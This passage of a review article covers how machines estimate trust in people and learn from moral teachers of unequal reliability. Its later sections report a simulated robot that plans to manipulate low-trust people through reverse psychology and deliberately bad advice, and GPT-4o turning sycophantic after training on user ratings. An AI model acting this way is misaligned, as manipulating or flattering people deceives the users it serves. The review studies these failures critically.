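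Hardly anyone lied or gave up, even in a group whose members imagined being paid by their personal score, so the study provided little evidence about signs of integrity. Speed was strongly correlated with the number of successful deliveries to one of the agents (0.7), as one would expect. Favouring that agent was only weakly correlated with the goodwill that players said they felt towards it (0.3). Of the 50 players asked about their goals, 26 said they chose products that looked easiest from the icon, and 25 said they chose those that were closest. An agent that treated favouritism as a sign of benevolence might therefore be measuring how close the products were. The agents in the study did not learn, and the study had no independent measure of how trustworthy the players were.

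In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) built RescueBot, an agent that updates its trust in a human partner. The two search for disaster victims in a simple computer game. RescueBot keeps a competence belief and a willingness belief about its partner for each kind of task, both starting at 0, and adds them to get a trust score between −1 and 1. Each observation moves a belief up or down by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. RescueBot also tracks how consistent the evidence has been, and acts on its trust only when it has enough confidence in it.

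A false report about a critically injured victim lowers both beliefs by 0.4, so one such report can take the score from 0 to −0.8 (ignoring an adjustment for the person's preferences). The same error about a mildly injured victim lowers them half as much. This weighting has moral content, but the designers chose it and RescueBot never revises it.

RescueBot also treats errors as lies. If a critical victim isn't where the partner reported, it tells him that he lied, although he may have pressed the wrong button. Its trust score also falls when he reports a victim without first announcing that he would search the area. The score therefore mixes truthfulness with following procedure, and could discourage people from reporting victims.

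The experiment, with 120 participants, tested ways of communicating the score but did not test the score's accuracy. Participants rated their trust in RescueBot at 3.66 out of 5 when it said nothing about its trust in them, and between 4.09 and 4.24 in the four versions that explained it. A bar chart without explanations made no significant difference. In three of the five versions that showed or explained the score, RescueBot also rated participants as more competent, perhaps because they used the feedback to decide how to act. Its scores for participants stayed high throughout, so the study provides little evidence about how people react to a machine that distrusts them.

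A machine can also ask people what they are willing to do. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, had 72 participants work with two virtual robots on rescue missions, and only one of the robots divided the tasks according to the participant's stated willingness. Participants preferred that robot, but they did not trust it significantly more or think the team worked significantly more smoothly. Participants who could change the plan performed better. The game was designed to make some tasks unpleasant, and the instructions told participants to dislike going into water, so the study itself partly determined their preferences.

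### A robot that can explain its own failures

*Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* suggests that people who lose trust in a failing machine may become less willing to cooperate with it, which would make them less reliable partners. Some researchers therefore study the human's trust in the robot. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) have a robot infer how much a person trusts it.

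In *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues want robots to earn people's trust by explaining what went wrong. In their version of Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, a human trustor delegates a task to NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot breaks the task into actions and links each action to the beliefs it depends on. Walking requires enough battery power, for example, and holding a box requires that the box has not been dropped. If one of these conditions fails, the robot can say which one.

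Castelfranchi and colleagues demonstrated this with a NAO robot that carried a box across a room. The demonstration had no human participants, and the robot did not learn a trust score for anyone. The researchers left help-seeking and replanning to future work.

A self-model like this could also make Pepper fairer to its informants. If Pepper's camera failed and it missed a sticker that was where a helper had pointed, it would record his advice as a lie. A robot that first checked whether its camera was working could leave that round out of his record.

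## Learning from moral teachers of unequal reliability

Pepper could check an informant's advice by looking for the sticker. An agent that learns right and wrong from people often has no such check, because it cannot tell by observation whether a moral verdict was correct. Since its teachers differ in reliability, it needs another way to decide how much weight to give each verdict.

### A judge who names the duty and the reason

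In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that gets its moral rules from verdicts. The agent is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It must carry a package across a narrow bridge over a river. People wander about and sometimes fall in, and if the agent bumps into someone on the bridge, it knocks them into the water. Anyone in the water eventually drowns unless the agent pulls them out.

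Each of the agent's moral rules links a fact to a duty, as in "if someone is drowning, rescue them", and one rule can rank above another. At each step, the agent finds the rules that apply and checks whether any single action would satisfy all of them. If none would, it drops the lower-ranked rule, or drops one at random if the conflicting rules have no ranking. It then removes every action that breaks a remaining duty and chooses among the rest.

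The agent starts with no rules at all. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, watches it and speaks up only when it breaks a duty. The judge names the duty and the reason for it, such as "you should have rescued her, because she was drowning". The agent then makes two changes:

- It adds the rule linking that reason to that duty, if it doesn't have the rule already.
- It ranks this rule above all the rules it was following when it went wrong.

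Suppose the agent has learned both to rescue people and to wait while someone is on the bridge, but has not ranked these duties. When a person on the bridge blocks its way to a drowning man, it picks a duty at random and waits. The judge says that it should have rescued the man. The agent already has the rescue rule, so it only adds a ranking that puts rescue first whenever the two duties conflict.

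This is an efficient way to learn, since one correction covers every later case with the same facts, but a bad correction spreads just as widely. The update cannot represent doubt about the judge, and it handles disagreement between judges badly. If a second judge sees the agent push someone off the bridge during a rescue and says that it should have waited, the agent adds the opposite ranking. The published procedure never deletes a ranking, so each rule now outranks the other. If the procedure is taken literally, the two rules cancel each other, and the agent has no duty left to act on in the case where it most needs one. A program that overwrote the old ranking would avoid this, but it would always follow the most recent judge. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave the problem to future research. For their first implementation, they planned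 to use a program as the judge because its feedback would always be consistent.

### The agent on the bridge

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built the agent and tested it in simulation, mostly on a seven-by-seven grid. One neural network learned to deliver the package, another to rescue people, and a third to predict which moves would push somebody off the bridge. The judge, a program that put rescue first, gave feedback for 100 episodes.

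Over the next 1,000 episodes, the agent acted as the judge had taught it. It delivered the package every time and completed the rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. It pushed a person off the bridge 44 times, exactly the number of episodes in which its two duties conflicted.

A comparison agent learned from rewards alone, with the moral rewards weighted heavily enough to guarantee that the best strategy was also the most ethical. It completed the rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone was in the water, and it never pushed anyone. It had learned that a drowning person could survive one more time step, so it let the person on the bridge move away first. It had also learned where people fell in, and it waited for them there.

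The comparison agent behaved better on these numbers. Dargasz replies that it had exploited quirks of one simulation, since people in real rivers don't drown after a fixed time. The judge was assumed not to know the simulation's drowning time, and putting rescue first is a reasonable policy without that knowledge.

She then made the simulation random and started every episode in the dilemma. A collision now had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed 456 people. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it completed only 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. Its ranking stayed the same because its rules do not include probabilities. Dargasz considers this an advantage, since an agent trained on rewards might change its priorities abruptly at some probability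 that nobody had chosen. She also admits that people may resent the ranking when the chance of drowning is 30%, and that there could be a probability at which it ought to change. The comparison agent's method works only in a world without chance, so there is no evidence of how an agent trained on rewards would have done here.

### Does consistency make it trustworthy?

Dargasz argues that the agent is morally trustworthy because it has reliable competence, since it applies the same reasons in every case, and reliable willingness, since its design binds it to act on the duties it derives. People can also inspect its rules, so their trust can be well informed.

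Dargasz says openly that the argument depends on the judge's reasoning being sound. An agent whose judge never mentioned drowning people would consistently walk past them, yet it would be just as willing to do its duty as it understood it. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent *has* favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist do. The design secures only internal justification, so external justification depends on the judge.

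An agent can also reason competently and still lack ability, the first of the three factors that Mayer and colleagues list. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fell in, the agent completed only 99 rescues in 396 episodes. It still had the right rule, but its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. In another test, she moved a person who stood permanently on one bridge to the other bridge, and the agent pushed people in 438 times over 1,000 episodes without ever detecting a conflict. Someone who inspected only its rules would have found nothing wrong. The comparison agent did even worse when the dangerous spot moved (61 rescues in 791 episodes) and had to relearn everything, whereas Dargasz could fix the reason-based agent by replacing one network.

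Dargasz would like the judge to be a person or a group rather than a program with rules written in advance. She suggests including ethicists and starting the agent off with some reasons that many ethical theories support. She is wary of public opinion, because an agent taught by it would treat whatever is popular as right. These suggestions would probably improve the verdicts on average, but they would not give the agent a way to decide which of two sincere judges to believe when they disagree.

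### Several judges at once

A system can also have several judges from the start. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, used separate agents for learning and judging. The judging agents hold moral values written as logical rules and reward the learning agents according to how well each action respects those values. The setting is a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network in which buildings both produce and consume energy. A related study, *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, rewards households, offices and schools for behaviour such as meeting their own needs, keeping comfort equal between buildings and not over-consuming.

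The learners in the 2021 experiments adapted to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed partway through. Separating the judges from the learner lets designers correct a judge without rebuilding the learner, and lets a regulator read the judge's rules without understanding neural networks.

AJAR is a framework with the same division of labour that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes. Each judge handles one moral value, weighs the arguments for and against an action, and turns them into a number. The system then merges all the judges' numbers with the reward for the task itself, which can hide disagreement among the judges. If three judges score one action 1, 1 and −1, and each give another action 1/3, a plain average is 1/3 for both, so the learner can't tell a serious objection from mild approval by every judge. Chaput (2022) described work in progress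 on having the system learn about such dilemmas explicitly, together with human users.

These judges apply different values and may apply them equally well. If a designer gave the equality judge a low trust score because it often disagreed with the other two, the system would give less weight to equality. This mistake is easier to make with human teachers, because nobody has labelled them by the value they represent.

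### A model of a fallible teacher

Reward learning treats teachers more statistically. The system shows a person two options, asks which is better, and estimates each option's value from many such judgments. Developers train language models this way, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

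People make mistakes, so the standard model treats each answer as partly random. If *U*(*a*) and *U*(*b*) are the true values of two options, the chance that a teacher prefers *a* is

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*))))

The parameter *β* is the teacher's reliability. A teacher with *β* = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large *β* nearly always picks the better option. The model also reflects that close calls are harder. If two actions differ in value by 1, a nurse with *β* = 2.2 picks the better one 90% of the time and a relative with *β* = 0.41 picks it 60% of the time. If they differ by 2, the figures rise to about 99% and 69%.

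Most systems use a single *β* for every teacher. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that three well-known language model projects made this assumption even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. They also cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues (2025) that no single teacher of this kind can represent a mixed group.

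For example, suppose half the teachers always choose the better option and the other half guess. The better option then wins 75% of the comparisons, however much better it is. A system that assumes one teacher with *β* = 1 will estimate a difference of about 1.1 for every such pair. It would rate a brusque nurse and a negligent one as equally far below a good one. Nobody in the group thinks so, and the error doesn't shrink with more data.

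### Choosing whom to ask

If teachers differ, the system can choose which one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studied this choice for a system that knows each teacher's *β* in advance. Freedman and colleagues extended this work to a system that must also decide when to stop asking and act.

The paper's main test is a program that recommends conferences to a student. Three professors can tell it which kinds of paper are more relevant to her. One answers at random (*β* = 0), one almost at random (0.01), and one very accurately (50). At each step the program either recommends a conference or asks a professor, and if it asks, it can't recommend anything that day. Over 1,000 steps on each of 20 versions of the problem, a program that planned when to ask and which professor to ask earned the most reward and learned the most accurate values. Programs that asked for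 a fixed period and then stopped did worse, as did a version that could choose when to ask but not which professor.

An agent can sometimes learn more from a fallible teacher than from a perfect one, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how much better one option is than the other, while a perfect teacher's answers show only which is better. A teacher with *β* = 0.5 picks the better of two options 82% of the time if they differ by 3, and 62% of the time if they differ by 1. This works only if the teacher is no more than moderately noisy. The professor with *β* = 0.01 would pick the better option 50.75% and 50.25% of the time in the same two cases, and the agent would need to ask about 40,000 questions to tell these rates apart with any confidence.

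Reliability can also depend on the question. A nurse may be a good judge of whether a treatment is too painful to continue but a poor judge of whether it offends a patient's religion. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) modelled this by letting *β* vary with what the teacher is comparing. They trained a simulated walking figure on feedback from four simulated teachers, each an expert on a different part of the task. The figure's average score was 259 when the system picked teachers at random and 890 when it always asked the teacher who knew most about the question. On a pole-balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756, but the results varied so much over five runs that this gain is less certain.

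These numbers are an upper limit on what choosing teachers can achieve, because Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the system each teacher's true expertise, which they say would be impossible with real people. Their teachers, like the professors, were programs. In another of Freedman and colleagues' tests, the "teachers" were medical tests for COVID-19. So the case for choosing teachers is good in theory and in simulation, but how well a system could choose among human moral teachers is an open question.

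### A nurse and a relative

Once the system has estimated each teacher's accuracy, combining their verdicts is simple. Suppose a care robot raised its voice to get a patient to take his pills, and initially thought this was equally likely to have been right or wrong. A nurse, whose verdicts are correct 90% of the time, says it was wrong. A relative of the patient, whose verdicts are correct 60% of the time, says it was right.

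If the act was wrong, the nurse got it right and the relative made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the act was right, the nurse made the mistake, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. By Bayes's rule,

P(wrong) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86

If the relative had an accuracy of 0.9 and the nurse 0.6, the same two statements would give 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14. The robot's moral conclusion would reverse even though both people still judged the act the same way, because only their accuracy figures would have changed. The source of those figures therefore matters as much as the verdicts.

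Several less reliable teachers can also outweigh a more reliable one. It would take six relatives at 0.6 to outvote the nurse, provided they formed their opinions independently. If all six were repeating what one uncle had said, they should count as one relative, and the answer would still be 0.86. A robot that treated them as independent would give the uncle's opinion more weight for each person who repeated it.

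### Is the dissenter wrong?

The example assumes that there is a correct verdict and that the robot knows how often each person reaches it. For factual questions, a system can sometimes estimate people's accuracy from how often they agree, without access to the right answers.

Write each teacher's accuracy as *p* and let *x* = 2*p* − 1, so that a coin-flipper has *x* = 0 and a perfect teacher *x* = 1. If two teachers make their mistakes independently and agree a fraction *c* of the time, then 2*c* − 1 = *x*₁*x*₂. With three teachers there are three such equations and three unknowns. Say that the nurse agrees with the relative 58% of the time and with a doctor 74% of the time, and that the relative and the doctor agree 56% of the time. Then for the nurse

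*x*² = (0.16 × 0.48) / 0.12 = 0.64

so *x* is 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives 0.6 for the relative and 0.8 for the doctor.

This result explains why agreement among teachers is some evidence of their reliability. But it assumes that they err independently, that each question has one right answer, and that they are right more often than wrong, since accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 would produce exactly the same agreement. All three assumptions can fail in morals. A whole profession or generation may share a mistake, as most people once did about slavery, and on some questions people disagree because they value different things.

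A system that treats the majority verdict as correct will rate a dissenter as a bad teacher. Suppose ten teachers judge 100 cases. They all agree on 80, but on the other 20, which concern lying to patients with dementia to calm them, eight teachers approve and the same two object. The system will score the eight at 100% and the two at 80%, even though the two may be the most careful of the ten.

Tracking expertise by topic, which helped with the walking figure, makes this worse. The objectors have disagreed with the majority about lying to patients 20 times out of 20, so the beta formula gives each of them a score of 1/22 on that topic. The system treats them like a consistent liar in the sticker game and counts what they say as evidence for the opposite. The next time one of them objects to a lie, the system raises its odds that the lie is acceptable by a factor of 21.

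Freedman and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that all teachers share the same values and differ only in how well they express them. They warn that reliability estimates could track seniority, education or cultural background, which would lead the system to ask some groups less often. They recommend auditing the estimates for bias and limiting how unequally the system may distribute its questions.

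### A system that agrees with itself

A system may also score teachers against its own conclusions, especially when it has nobody else to ask. Suppose it has two teachers who disagree about every case, and both start with a score of 1/2. On the first case the scores are tied, so the system flips a coin and sides with teacher A. It records a good outcome for A and a bad one for B, and their scores become 2/3 and 1/3.

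In the second case, A's support makes her verdict twice as likely to be right as B's. B's opposition doubles the odds to 4 to 1, because the system now rates B as usually wrong. The system therefore accepts A's verdict, and again raises A's score and lowers B's. After *n* cases the odds in A's favour are (*n* + 1)² to 1. After ten they are 121 to 1, and the system assigns A's next verdict a probability of over 99%.

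In the meantime, the system has learned only that A and B disagree. If the coin had landed the other way, it would be over 99% sure of B. Giving partial credit, so that A gets 0.8 of a good outcome when the system is 80% sure of her, slows the process, but any small preference still grows.

This drift is hard to catch because the system appears to improve by its own measures. It keeps judging its trusted teacher to be right, its confidence rises, and its scores become more stable. Real systems will have more than two teachers, who will agree about many things, so the drift should usually be slower than described here. But it will be strongest on contested questions, where it does the most damage.

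### Checks from outside the loop

The obvious remedy is to score teachers on questions whose answers don't depend on the system. In Freedman and colleagues' model, the system gives every teacher the same pair of options, one of which is known to be worse. If a teacher picks the worse option with frequency *P*, her reliability is ln(1/*P* − 1), up to a scale shared by all teachers. A teacher who errs 10% of the time scores 2.2, and one who errs 40% of the time scores 0.41. In simulations with one good teacher, whose reliability was set at 1, and one who chose almost at random, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to identify a teacher who is guessing but too large to rank two decent ones.

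Some moral questions have settled answers. Nearly everybody agrees, for example, that it is worse to hit a patient than to bring his tea late. But such questions are settled because they are easy. The relative from the earlier example correctly answers 98% of questions where the difference in value is 10, so he has about a 70% chance of getting 20 of them all right. The nurse would almost certainly do so too. A test made of such questions will therefore often fail to separate two people whose accuracy on close calls is 0.9 and 0.6. Harder questions would separate them better, but somebody would have to decide the answers, and the test would start to measure agreement with whoever wrote it.

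Asking a teacher the same question twice partly solves this problem. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring expertise from how much a teacher's answers to similar questions vary. A person who errs at random 40% of the time will repeat her own verdict only 52% of the time, while one who errs 10% of the time will repeat it 82% of the time. A principled objector will nearly always repeat hers, which is evidence that she isn't careless. But a bigot will nearly always repeat his too, so consistency can't show whether a dissenter is right.

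The reasons that the reason-based agent's judge has to give with each verdict offer another clue, though nobody seems to have used them this way, so this is only a suggestion. If the nurse says that shouting was wrong because the patient was frightened, and the relative says that it was fine because he is deaf and wasn't frightened, they disagree about a fact that the robot may be able to check. If they agree that he was frightened but disagree about whether the pills mattered more, neither has made a factual mistake, and the robot should leave their accuracy scores alone. This works only if people give their real reasons, which they often don't.

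When teachers disagree about values, the system can model each group or person separately instead of averaging them. Freedman and colleagues mention several such methods, including one by Poddar and colleagues (2024) that infers a profile for each user of a language model. They also cite Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes representing different stakeholders' values explicitly when filtering an AI system's output. With separate models, the system would no longer treat the two teachers who object to lying as unreliable because they disagree with the other eight.

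A system that learns a separate model for each group needs to identify which people belong together, and small groups will provide few verdicts to learn from. A separate model also preserves a group's errors along with its values. If a family wrongly believes a drug is poison, its model will classify giving it as wrong. Accurate models also don't settle what the robot should do when groups disagree. If a patient's family wants his diagnosis kept from him and the hospital staff think he has a right to know, two accurate models will predict both views, but the robot must still decide what to tell him when he asks. Freedman and colleagues leave the question of how to combine such views to social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, where it remains open.

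## Learning from how much people trust the machine

Most people who deal with a care robot will never tell it whether it acted morally, but their behaviour shows how much they trust it. A patient might follow the robot's advice for a month and then start to ignore it without explaining why. Some designs estimate the trust score a person would give the machine and adjust the machine's behaviour to it. This reverses the roles in the earlier sections, because the person is now the trustor.

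### Estimating a person's trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapt the beta formula to this task. The robot keeps a total *G* of the person's good experiences with it and a total *B* of her bad ones. Each success adds *g* to the first total and each failure adds *b* to the second. Her predicted trust is then

Trust = *G* / (*G* + *B*)

The two starting totals and the two increments differ from person to person. If all four are 1, the formula is the same as Jøsang and Ismail's.

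Guo and Yang chose this form to match three earlier findings: people's trust depends on how much they trusted the machine a moment ago, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it settles down with experience. If the robot succeeds a fraction *r* of the time, trust settles at

*rg* / (*rg* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

This equals *r* only if successes and failures count equally. In one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, *g* is 20 and *b* is 50. A person's trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would then settle at 18/23, or about 0.78, and more experience with the robot would not bring it closer to 0.9. Someone who weighed successes and failures equally would reach the same level of trust in a robot that succeeded only 78% of the time. So the robot needs to know how a person weighs successes and failures before it can learn anything about its own conduct from her trust.

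Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, who had each done 100 surveillance tasks with four simulated drones and rated their trust after every task. To predict one person's trust, the model learned typical parameters from the other 38, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models restricted to the same kind of data.

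It worked less well for "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. A few "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people who searched 100 virtual houses on a drone's advice. The disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the others and were less extroverted than the oscillators. Low trust can therefore reflect a person's temperament, and a robot that always took it as a sign of wrongdoing would misread disbelievers.

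Between ratings, Guo and Yang's model predicts trust only from the robot's successes and failures, so its predictions contain no new information about the person. If the designers define success wrongly, the predicted trust will rise while the person grows increasingly annoyed, until she gives another rating or stops following the robot's recommendations.

### A robot that gains from distrust

A robot that can predict a person's trust can also plan to change it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. Before each site, the robot advises the person whether to put on protective gear, which slows her down. The more she trusts the robot, the more likely she is to follow its advice. When she doesn't follow it, she either uses her own judgment or does the opposite.

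If the robot assumed that she would do the opposite of what it recommended when her trust was low, its best plan was to manipulate her by recommending the reverse of what it wanted. A person who reliably disobeys is as easy to steer as one who reliably obeys, just as a consistent liar in the sticker game is as informative as a helper. Because failures lower trust faster than successes raise it, a robot with middling trust could make her response predictable sooner by giving bad advice than by giving good advice.

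Guo and colleagues corrected this by giving the robot a bonus for gaining trust through accurate recommendations, with larger bonuses at the early sites. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus hardly affected the mission. When trust started at 0.33 and people did the opposite of what the robot recommended, as it assumed they would, the bonus lowered an accurate robot's average mission score from −768 to −833 but raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. When people used their own judgment instead, the bonus improved the score from −809 to −763.

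The bonus also stopped working at the last site, where the robot went back to manipulating people who had little trust in it because it had no later visits to gain from. An incentive to keep a person's trust rewards honesty only while the robot expects to meet that person again.

Trust is also a poor goal because maximising it alone may not improve the team's performance. Guo and colleagues report this finding from *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), in which a robot cleared a table with a person. The person's trust rose when the robot picked up an object successfully and fell when it failed. A robot that picked up only plastic bottles could become highly trusted and leave all the wine glasses on the table.

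### Learning how a person weighs safety against time

Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang then had the robot learn about something closer to a moral question. In their experiments, a participant guides a soldier through 40 sites that may hide gunmen. At each site, a drone estimates the danger and a software agent, which the researchers call the robot, recommends going in directly or sending an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy but prevents injury. Participants must protect the soldier and finish quickly, and they decide for themselves how much each goal matters.

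The robot represents this priority as a weight between 0 and 1 for the soldier's health, with the rest going to time. It learns the weight from whether the participant follows its recommendations. In its model, a participant with trust *t* follows a recommendation with probability

P(follows) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*

where *q* is the probability that she would have chosen the same action by herself.

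Under this formula, the more a participant trusts the robot, the less it can learn about her values from her agreement. Suppose it recommends going in directly. Someone who cares mostly about time would do this anyway in 90% of cases, and someone who cares mostly about safety in only 10%. If the participant's trust is 0.2, she follows the recommendation with a probability of 0.92 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, so her agreement is fairly good evidence that she cares about time. If her trust is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.91, and her agreement reveals almost nothing. A refusal always favours the safety-minded explanation by nine to one.

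*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compared three strategies. The "non-learner" assumes that the participant shares its weights. The "non-adaptive learner" learns her weights and uses them to predict her trust and behaviour, but still acts on its own. The "adaptive learner" replaces its weights with hers. Every participant completed one mission with each strategy, without being told which was which.

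In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot started with a good estimate of what people like them cared about, based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 students, it started without any such estimate. The performance score combines the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time, weighted by each participant's stated priorities.

| Experiment and measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
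|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Good starting estimate: performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No starting estimate: average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting estimate: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| No starting estimate: performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

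With a good starting estimate, adapting made no significant difference to trust, agreement, workload or performance. Participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner in future than on the non-learner (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), perhaps because its small adjustments made it less predictable. Without a starting estimate, adapting significantly raised trust and agreement and lowered workload, but still made no significant difference to performance. Individual scores varied widely in both experiments, so they could have missed a modest effect on performance.

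*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) had reported similar gains in trust with 12 students. Some or all of these students may be among the 24, so the result is probably not independent support.

Bhat and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the flat performance. The screen showed participants the danger and the likely delay, so they could make good decisions by themselves and chose much the same actions whatever the robot recommended. The adaptive learner gained their trust by recommending what they were going to do anyway. This was harmless here because the study measured success by their own priorities.

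### What a loss of trust can reveal

Still, there is a good case for using trust as a signal. People provide some evidence of their trust when they use a machine repeatedly, whereas the moral teachers in the previous section had to stop and judge an action. Designers can also use the signal to find a value conflict they hadn't thought of. In the second experiment, participants' trust in the non-adaptive robots ended at about a third of the scale because the robots gave health and time equal weight, a seemingly sensible neutral choice, while most participants cared more about the soldier's health. A designer who looked only at performance would have found no significant difference between the robots.

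A care robot could have the same problem. It might hurry patients through washing to keep to a schedule and still meet every target its designers set. If patients began to refuse its help, that would be a reason to ask whether the schedule was undermining their dignity, even if none of them had said so.

But trust reveals such conflicts only under some conditions. In simulations for *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a mismatch between the robot's values and the person's cost trust only when the risk was high. A simplified version of their set-up, without the drone's scan, shows why. Meeting a gunman unprotected costs 10 units of health and sending the vehicle costs 10 units of time. Suppose that the person gives health a weight of 0.8 and time 0.2, and that 30% of sites hide a gunman. Her expected costs are

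Going in directly: 0.8 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.4

Sending the vehicle: 0.2 × 10 = 2

A robot that shares her values recommends the vehicle. At 70% of the sites there is no gunman, so the vehicle has wasted her time and she counts the recommendation as a failure. A robot that weights both goals equally compares 1.5 with 5 and recommends going in directly, which turns out well at those same sites. If successes and failures affect her equally, her trust will settle at 0.3 in the robot that shares her values and at 0.7 in the one that doesn't.

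If 70% of the sites hide a gunman, both robots make the same recommendations as before and the trust levels swap. Trust is then a good guide to shared values, but in the low-risk case the person puts more trust in the robot whose values differ from theirs, because they judge each recommendation by its outcome rather than by whether it was sensible given the odds. Bhat and colleagues similarly found that trust was generally low when person and robot were both extremely cautious, despite their agreement. A robot that learned from trust alone might become reckless in any job where disasters are rare.

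### Following a robot that has failed

People may also keep relying on a machine after they have good reason to stop. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had participants interact with a robot in an ordinary task, where they could see how it behaved. They then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and participants had to choose whether to follow the robot's directions. People followed the robot even when it had already performed badly.

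The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers could stop people following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it in the wrong direction, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggested several explanations. Participants may have realised that they were in no real danger, or followed out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. Many were young university students, who may be unusually trusting of technology. These doubts make it hard to say how people would behave in a real fire, but they also show why a robot shouldn't treat being followed as a sign of trust. Under Bhat and colleagues' formula, each decision to follow would be put down to trust or the person's own preference, as the formula has no term for politeness.

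Trust and reliance can also differ outside emergencies. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said that they trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge but found AI socially easier to approach. A tutoring program that measured trust by counting visitors would have counted visits made for convenience as trust in its answers.

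### When user ratings reward flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them.

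The company also wrote that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes. A constructed example shows how this can happen even if nobody touches the main signal. Suppose it gives an honest reply 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. Training that adds the ratings with a weight of *k* will favour flattery when

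0.7 + 0.8*k* > 1 + 0.4*k*

that is, when *k* is above 0.75.

The company's checks had a similar weakness. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer and how much they use it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the new model slightly "off", but that the company launched it because the results from users were positive. If users like being flattered, a flattering model will pass a test based on what they like, however many users take part. The testers' unease was more useful evidence because it didn't depend on that preference.

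OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users later see through, but it may not help when the flattery harms somebody else. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, that it had not fully recognised how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Such advice often concerns a partner, relative or friend, who cannot rate the answer.

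### Flattering advice in personal conflicts

A thumbs-up shows approval of one reply, which is not quite the same as trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured trust itself, along with the effect of flattery on people's moral judgment.

They began by testing 11 language models on questions from people seeking advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

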